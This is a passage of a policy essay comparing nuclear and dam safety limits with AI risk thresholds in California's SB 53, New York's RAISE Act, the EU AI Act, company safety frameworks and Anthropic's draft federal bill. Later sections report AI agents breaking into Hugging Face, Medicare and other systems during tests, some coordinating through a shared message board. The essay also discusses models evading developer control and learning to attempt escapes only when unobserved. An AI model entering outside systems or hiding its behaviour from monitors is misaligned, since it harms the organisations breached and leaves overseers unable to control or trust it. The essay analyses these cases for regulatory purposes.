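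The life-loss limit protects large communities, because a dam above a city could meet the failure limit and still have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people.

The last row of the table is an exception. The Bureau stops tightening the guideline at 1 in a million because further work on a dam that unlikely to fail would take money from dams that are much more likely to fail. A dam that could kill 10,000 people may therefore have an expected loss of 0.01 deaths a year, ten times the usual limit. To compensate, the Bureau expects engineers to look harder for practical improvements where more lives are at stake.

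Neither limit covered what happened at Oroville Dam in California in February 2017. Its spillway was badly damaged, but the dam didn't breach. More than 180,000 people had to evacuate, and repairs cost over $1 billion. Oroville led the Bureau to start examining serious incidents without a breach. The Bureau's engineers now estimate roughly how likely these incidents are and what they would cost, but it has set no numerical limit for them.

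### What an AI regulator could borrow

The order of the NRC's derivation would suit AI well. It starts from an acceptable risk of death, then uses an explicit severity figure, 3%, to convert that risk into a limit on accidents. Anyone who thinks 3% is wrong can substitute another number and see how the limit changes.

The Bureau's use of two limits is also useful for AI. Suppose AI leads to 1,000 more attacks on village clinics, each causing $20,000 in damage. The total of $20 million is only 4% of the earlier $500 million limit, so a regulator who looked only at total damage might ignore the attacks. A second limit, on any clinic's yearly chance of being attacked, would protect these clinics, much as the Bureau's failure limit protects the few people below a remote dam.

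A harm limit can also cap the risk to one person, as the NRC's did. Severity is then that person's probability of dying if the event happens, which can't exceed 100%. Even if the NRC staff had assumed that a release kills everyone nearby, their limit would have been one release in 2 million reactor-years. The same goal would limit a pandemic that kills everyone to one in 2 million years, which is far more usable than the billions of years that came from limiting total expected deaths.

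However, this approach does not account for how many people face the risk. If 1,000 people live near a reactor and each has a 5 in 10 million chance of being killed each year, one death is expected every 2,000 years. The same risk to each of the world's eight billion people would mean 4,000 expected deaths a year. A regulator worried about pandemics would therefore also need a limit on total deaths, as the Bureau has for dams, and would again have to estimate how large a pandemic might be.

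Neither agency makes decisions on its numbers alone, although both have better models than any AI regulator. The NRC decided in 1990 that risk estimates were still too uncertain for its numerical objectives to serve as licensing standards. The Bureau can leave a dam alone if its estimated risk is above the guidelines and engineers make a good case, and it can order work on a dam whose risk is below them. This matches the GovAI paper's advice that AI risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them.

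### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear and dam engineers can model how an accident leads to deaths. The death toll from a reactor accident depends on the size of the release, the weather and how quickly people leave. The death toll from a dam failure depends mainly on how severe the flood is and how much warning people get. But the Bureau's estimates of death rates rest on only about 60 past cases, none of which involved the rapid flooding of a very large city. Most AI harms have no comparable model, and there are hardly any past cases of biological attacks.

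Reactors and dams also change slowly. The NRC's safety goal policy has not changed since 1986, and the Surry study could stay useful for decades because the plants it represents kept running. AI companies replace their leading models within months, so a severity figure for AI-assisted attacks could soon be out of date.

The Bureau has a similar problem when it rebuilds a dam, because the crest may be lower than usual and the spillway may be blocked during construction. It looks for the main dangers at each stage and chooses precautions against them, and it doesn't treat an estimate below its guidelines as proof that the work is safe. A company that updates its model every few weeks has much the same problem, since people may be using a different version from the one it assessed.

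New designs can also look more familiar than they are. The designers of Teton Dam, which failed in 1976, replaced part of its rock foundation with soil in deep trenches. The trenches resembled a feature the Bureau had used many times, so nobody immediately saw the danger. AI developers could make the same mistake by assuming that a new model will behave like its predecessor because it has a similar design.

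The largest difference is that the accident models contain no adversary. In 1980, the advisory committee cited sabotage as a reason to doubt very low estimates of melting. But the NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 version of the goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk. It said it would do everything necessary to keep that risk very low, and it deals with attackers through separate security rules. In June 2026, it proposed changes to those rules that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says would dramatically weaken protection against terrorists, according to The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026).

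An attacker can make separate safeguards fail together. Suppose accidents damage a reactor core once in 10,000 years and the containment then fails one time in ten, giving a large radioactive release once in 100,000 years. A saboteur who knows the plant might disable the containment before damaging the core, and the one-in-ten figure would then no longer apply. Criminals who use AI can likewise look for victims with weak defences and wait until the people who could respond are away.

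Nuclear limits are therefore a better model for AI accidents, such as a faulty control system that cuts off a city's electricity, than for cyberattacks or biological weapons. For deliberate misuse, a regulator who followed nuclear practice would require specific security measures and set no numerical limit on how often attacks may succeed.

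## Events and harms in AI laws and company rules

The main AI laws don't limit how often attacks may succeed. American lawmakers have combined events with harm by listing a few kinds of incident and counting only those that cause at least a set amount of damage. AI companies mostly limit neither events nor harm, because they set capability thresholds.

### A list of events with a minimum harm

California enacted its law on frontier AI, SB 53, in September 2025. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

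- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something without oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act has the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

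This is a harm-defined event with a restriction on its cause. An incident has to be on the list and also do enough harm, so the combined form covers less than either part would alone:

| Incident | On the list? | Enough harm? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model escapes its developer's control and does no damage | Yes | No | No |
| Criminals direct a model through a cyberattack that does $3 billion in damage | No | Yes | No |
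| A model's wrong medical advice kills 60 people | No | Yes | No |
| Terrorists kill 60 people with a pathogen they made with a model's expert help | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The definition excludes attacks that people direct. Read literally, this leaves out the ransomware attacks in the earlier examples, however much damage they do, because the gangs choose the victims and run the attacks themselves.

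Developers can use the list to decide what to look for. Without it, they would have to consider every way a model could contribute to $1 billion in damage, including through an error in a bridge design. But like any event threshold, the list covers only dangers that someone anticipated.

The minimum harm requirement excludes trivial cases. For example, an AI agent that keeps deleting old files after its user tells it to stop has evaded the user's control, but that is not a catastrophe.

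The words "single incident" exclude damage that builds up gradually. If a model steals $20,000 from each of 100,000 people, the $2 billion total counts only when all the thefts are a single incident.

The definition uses "foreseeable and material" instead of a probability, so one official might consider a 1 in 100 chance of disaster material, while another might also include a 1 in 10,000 chance.

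SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities and what they do in response. It doesn't ban models that pose a catastrophic risk, and each company chooses its own thresholds. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, but it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

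The figures have little visible justification. An earlier version of the bill used a threshold of more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final figures equate 50 casualties with $1 billion, or $20 million per casualty, and count a serious injury the same as a death.

Stephen Casper, who co-wrote a Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism, told the Harvard Gazette in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that his team used thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage because some AI laws do. As with the one-in-a-million limit in other industries, the shared use of these figures doesn't show that anyone reached them independently.

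### The European definition

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its harm and has no list of events. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes any of the following:

- someone's death, or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

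CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts American bills, which use high figures for deaths and damage, with the EU's broader set of harms. One death from a model's wrong medical advice could count as a serious incident in the EU, while 60 such deaths wouldn't meet California's definition of catastrophic risk. However, the EU definition gives no figure for property damage, so it is unclear how large a loss has to be to qualify.

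This definition decides what companies must report. A separate code of practice covers how they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. Companies that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. As in California, they choose their own risk levels. They define these mainly by what a model can do, and may add estimates of harm.

### What company rules limit

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compared the cyber thresholds of three companies in July 2026. Google DeepMind's is the closest to a harm threshold. It applies when a model gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", relative to a world without generative AI. But the company doesn't say how much harm is severe, so an outsider can't tell whether $50 million a year would qualify.

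OpenAI uses capability thresholds. A model reaches the "High" level if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the "Critical" level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that a model can therefore reach OpenAI's High level without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold. For example, a model that can automate a whole attack has the ability OpenAI describes, but it may add almost no expected harm if only 20 vetted security firms can use it.

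Anthropic has no cyber threshold. It wrote in an earlier version of its safety policy that the right threshold for cyberattacks wasn't yet clear, and it dropped the category in version 3.0, from February 2026. The company still tests its models' hacking skills, but the policy doesn't specify a test result that would commit it to adding safeguards. Its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, are mainly about capability.

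Meta's February 2025 framework bases its thresholds on outcomes that Meta doesn't want its models to uniquely enable. One is a fully automated takeover of a well-protected company's network. This is an event rather than a harm, since attackers can take over a network without yet doing any damage.

xAI's framework of August 2025 does include a frequency. Its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. But answering a query is an early step, and nobody knows how many answers lead to an attack. The limit is also less strict than it looks. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one.

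The table compares these rules.

| Rule | What it covers | Amount of harm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, catastrophic risk | Listed events above a minimum harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Harm that has already happened | One death, or other serious harm | Not applicable |
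| Google DeepMind, cyber | Harm added by the model | "Severe scale" | No figure |
| OpenAI, cyber | Model ability | None | None |
| Anthropic, weapons | Model ability | Catastrophic, or far worse than Covid-19 | None |
| Meta, cyber | An event the model would uniquely enable | None | None |
| xAI, restricted queries | Answers the model gives | None | Fewer than 1 in 20 queries |

None of the five companies' rules in the table sets a maximum probability for an attack or for an amount of harm.

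Stelling and colleagues found that this is typical when they scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. Some criteria concern whether a company defines the most risk it will accept, in terms of probability and severity. All 12 companies scored below 25% on these criteria. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

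The scores depend partly on the evaluators' judgement, and they measure companies' written promises, which may differ from what the companies do. But Stelling and colleagues make a good point that a company that doesn't state how much risk is acceptable still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses. Outsiders can't easily see when that level rises.

### Reporting an incident and stopping a release

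A rule that requires a company to report an incident can have a much lower threshold than a rule that takes a model off the market, because an unnecessary report costs far less. Suppose a report costs $100,000, a suspension costs $500 million, and either might prevent a disaster that would cost $1 billion. Reports are worth their cost if more than 1 in 10,000 of them prevents such a disaster, while suspensions are worth theirs only if more than half of them do.

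This suggests using events to trigger reports, even if most events turn out to be harmless. Reports of harmless events would also give analysts the records they need to estimate how often events happen and how often they lead to harm.

SB 53 mostly doesn't do this. It gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
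- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, only the deception trigger can apply before anyone suffers harm, and it requires evidence about catastrophic risk. On a literal reading, a developer that discovers a group has made a biological weapon with its model's help doesn't have to report this if the weapon hasn't been used. The same is true if thieves copy a model's weights and nobody has yet been hurt.

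Developers have only 24 hours to alert the appropriate authority if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The incident must still meet one of the four descriptions, so this deadline doesn't add new kinds of event.

New York has the same 24-hour rule, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that developers there will have 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report other critical safety incidents. A shorter deadline means that officials learn of incidents sooner, though not necessarily that they learn of more.

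Proposals and codes have moved further towards thresholds based on events. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommends that developers report any theft or malicious alteration of a model's weights, even if no one is injured. The EU's code of practice adds an event to the AI Act's list of harms by asking companies to report within five days any serious cybersecurity breach involving their models.

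### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had shown some members of Congress a draft bill on frontier AI. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The harm would have to exceed California's figures of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

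The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. Independent evaluators would examine each company's models and have 72 hours to report any such risk to the department. The bill would also override some state laws.

The draft uses figures from California's SB 53 to determine when the government may intervene. In SB 53, they help determine which dangers companies must write about and which incidents they must report. A higher threshold makes sense for suspensions than for reports, but legislators who accepted these figures for a transparency law weren't deciding when to allow a suspension.

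The draft also requires the risk to be "imminent", which could matter more than the figures. A group might need several years to make a biological weapon with a model's help. If "imminent" means within weeks, the government couldn't block the model's release, even if many deaths were likely later. By the time the risk became imminent, the group might no longer need the model.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* points out that a model could pose a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage and still not meet the threshold. Suppose one model is certain to do $900 million in damage, while another has a 10% chance of doing $2 billion. The expected damage is $900 million for the first and $200 million for the second, but only the second could qualify for suspension, because a yes-or-no event depends only on whether the damage reaches the threshold.

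The rule would also exclude fraud, an objection that Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) raises. Fraud and other low-skill crimes made up most of the total in the earlier estimate of the damage AI adds to cybercrime. Most of these crimes cost each victim far less than $1 billion. Even a much lower minimum would miss many of them unless the rule added up separate incidents.

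#### The case for a high threshold

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft bill in a statement quoted by AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the figures came directly from California law and that companies would still be liable for smaller harms. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial, so courts should apply a meaningful standard to prevent abuse, but not one so high that the government never uses the power. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

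Anthropic has reason to worry about how officials would use such a power. In June, the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, said that people who take safety seriously might also want to limit emergency powers if they didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. But Anthropic also benefits from a high threshold because it is one of the companies the government could stop.

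A fixed amount of harm limits officials' discretion more than a word like "unsafe" would. But a judge would have to forecast the harm, and nobody can tell whether a future cyberattack would cost $900 million or $1.1 billion. In practice, the judge would decide whether a very large disaster was likely and imminent.

#### Criticism of the standard of proof

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected mainly to what the government would have to prove. In comments collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said the department would have to show in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge wouldn't defer to its view. The judge would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer. He concluded that the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it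 is now.

A competing bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also limits its emergency powers to catastrophic risks. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, these are risks of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Anthropic's draft sets almost the same minimum harm, but Bullock considers it weaker because it gives officials less power to write rules and to shut down models in an emergency.

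Mowshowitz wants officials to be able to stop a model first and argue about it in court later, because losing control of an advanced AI system might be impossible to reverse. That possibility is a reason to act on weaker evidence, whether a threshold is defined by events or by harm. But officials would then stop more models that turn out to be safe.

Anthropic's June framework included an option for an agency to act against a developer without estimating risk, if the developer hadn't published the required reports or its independent evaluator hadn't had enough time or access. A judge can check both conditions much more easily than the probability of a disaster. However, a company could complete every report and still release a dangerous model, so the framework also let the agency act when an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

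### AI agents in other people's systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. KQED reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions and that it was not yet clear whether the agents had taken data from Hugging Face's customers or partners.

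Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests ("Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests", Anadolu Agency). AI agents also entered a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Harvard Gazette reports that agents from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic got into hundreds of American and Australian systems during the year, including some run by governments.

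The established harm was much smaller than the figures in the laws. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) noted that no incident disclosed by the leading AI companies had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Losses below those levels could still vary widely. After a break-in, firms have to investigate and repair their systems, and people may lose their privacy even if nobody loses money.

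The table applies several thresholds to these cases.

| Threshold | Would the cases have crossed it? |
|---|---|
| No unauthorised entry into outside systems | Yes, all of them |
| Duty to report under SB 53 | No for Hugging Face, according to a state official |
| Duty to report under the EU code of practice | Probably for Hugging Face, if it applied and the breach counted as serious |
| Duty to report under Anthropic's draft bill | Yes where a model broke out of containment |
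| Suspension under Anthropic's draft bill | Only if a judge found an imminent risk of far greater harm |
| At most $500 million of damage a year | No, on the damage established |

Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. This is unsurprising, since SB 53 covers a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The public learned about the attack from the companies and outside investigators instead.

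Mowshowitz argues that any reasonable person would want such an attack reported, but that it wouldn't trigger anything unless it caused $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths. He is right about California's reporting rule. But according to Cimino, Anthropic's draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. The draft therefore requires a report of any such event, however little harm it causes, but sets a minimum harm for suspensions.

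The threshold for a suspension is based on the harm a model might do, so a break-in that did little damage could still help to meet it. The Commerce Department could argue that a model that broke into Hugging Face might soon break into a power company. The department would still have to convince a judge that the danger was imminent.

Whether a rule covers Anthropic's test breaches depends on how it defines the event. If the misconfigured tests mistakenly connected the models to the outside world, it is debatable whether the models "broke" containment. A rule about unauthorised entry into outside systems would cover the breaches either way.

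The Medicare case raises the question of which harms to count. If an agent reads thousands of patients' records and changes nothing, there may be no harm to count under a threshold based on deaths and dollars, but there could be thousands of harms under one that includes breaches of people's rights. Under an event threshold, this would count as one entry, the same as if the agent had seen no personal data.

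### Near misses or minor cases

These cases can be read as support for event thresholds. The break-ins could be recognised without estimating anyone's losses, and they showed, before there was a disaster, that companies had lost control of their agents. For much the same reason, nuclear regulators would take a partial reactor meltdown seriously even if it killed nobody.

The lack of a disaster so far is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose agents have entered 300 systems, and each entry had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion in damage. There would be a 74% chance of no such disaster, even though the expected damage would be $300 million. By the rule of three, 300 harmless entries are compatible with a chance of up to about 1% per entry. At that rate, the expected damage from another 300 entries would be $3 billion.

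The record is even weaker evidence if the entries weren't independent. A single group of agents may have entered many systems in the same way, so 300 entries might amount to only ten separate incidents. Ten harmless incidents are compatible with up to a 26% chance of disaster per incident.

Event thresholds can also be read as reacting to minor cases. An agent that opens one unprotected page would break a limit of zero unauthorised entries, just as an agent that shuts down a hospital would. If breaking the limit meant automatic suspension, several leading companies would have had to withdraw models that businesses and hospitals use every day, over incidents that were not shown to have caused deaths or very large losses.

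The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test and showed no sign of aiming to cause damage, so their break-ins may be a poor guide to what happens when criminals use the same models. The cases could look too reassuring, and a count of such break-ins wouldn't measure the danger from crime.

Both readings can be right, because one mainly concerns reporting and the other mainly concerns suspension. The cases strongly support a duty to report any unauthorised entry, since reporting takes little effort and California's rule did not cover an attack by hundreds of agents. They support automatic suspension much less strongly, because nobody has established how often an unauthorised entry leads to serious harm.

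A regulator could connect events and harms by requiring every report to describe what the agents could have damaged with the access they had. The regulator would then respond differently to an agent that can read a public dataset than to one that can switch off a city's water supply, even if neither did any harm. Investigators would still have to judge severity, but only for one known system instead of every possible attack.

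*Congress moves at tech pace* points out that reported escapes would fall whether a model was trained to stop trying or taught to try only when nobody is watching. A limit on reported entries could also penalise the companies that monitor their agents most closely. If one company detects 90% of 20 entries and another detects 10% of 100, the first reports 18 and the second reports 10. The regulator would have to check how well each company detects entries before comparing their reports.
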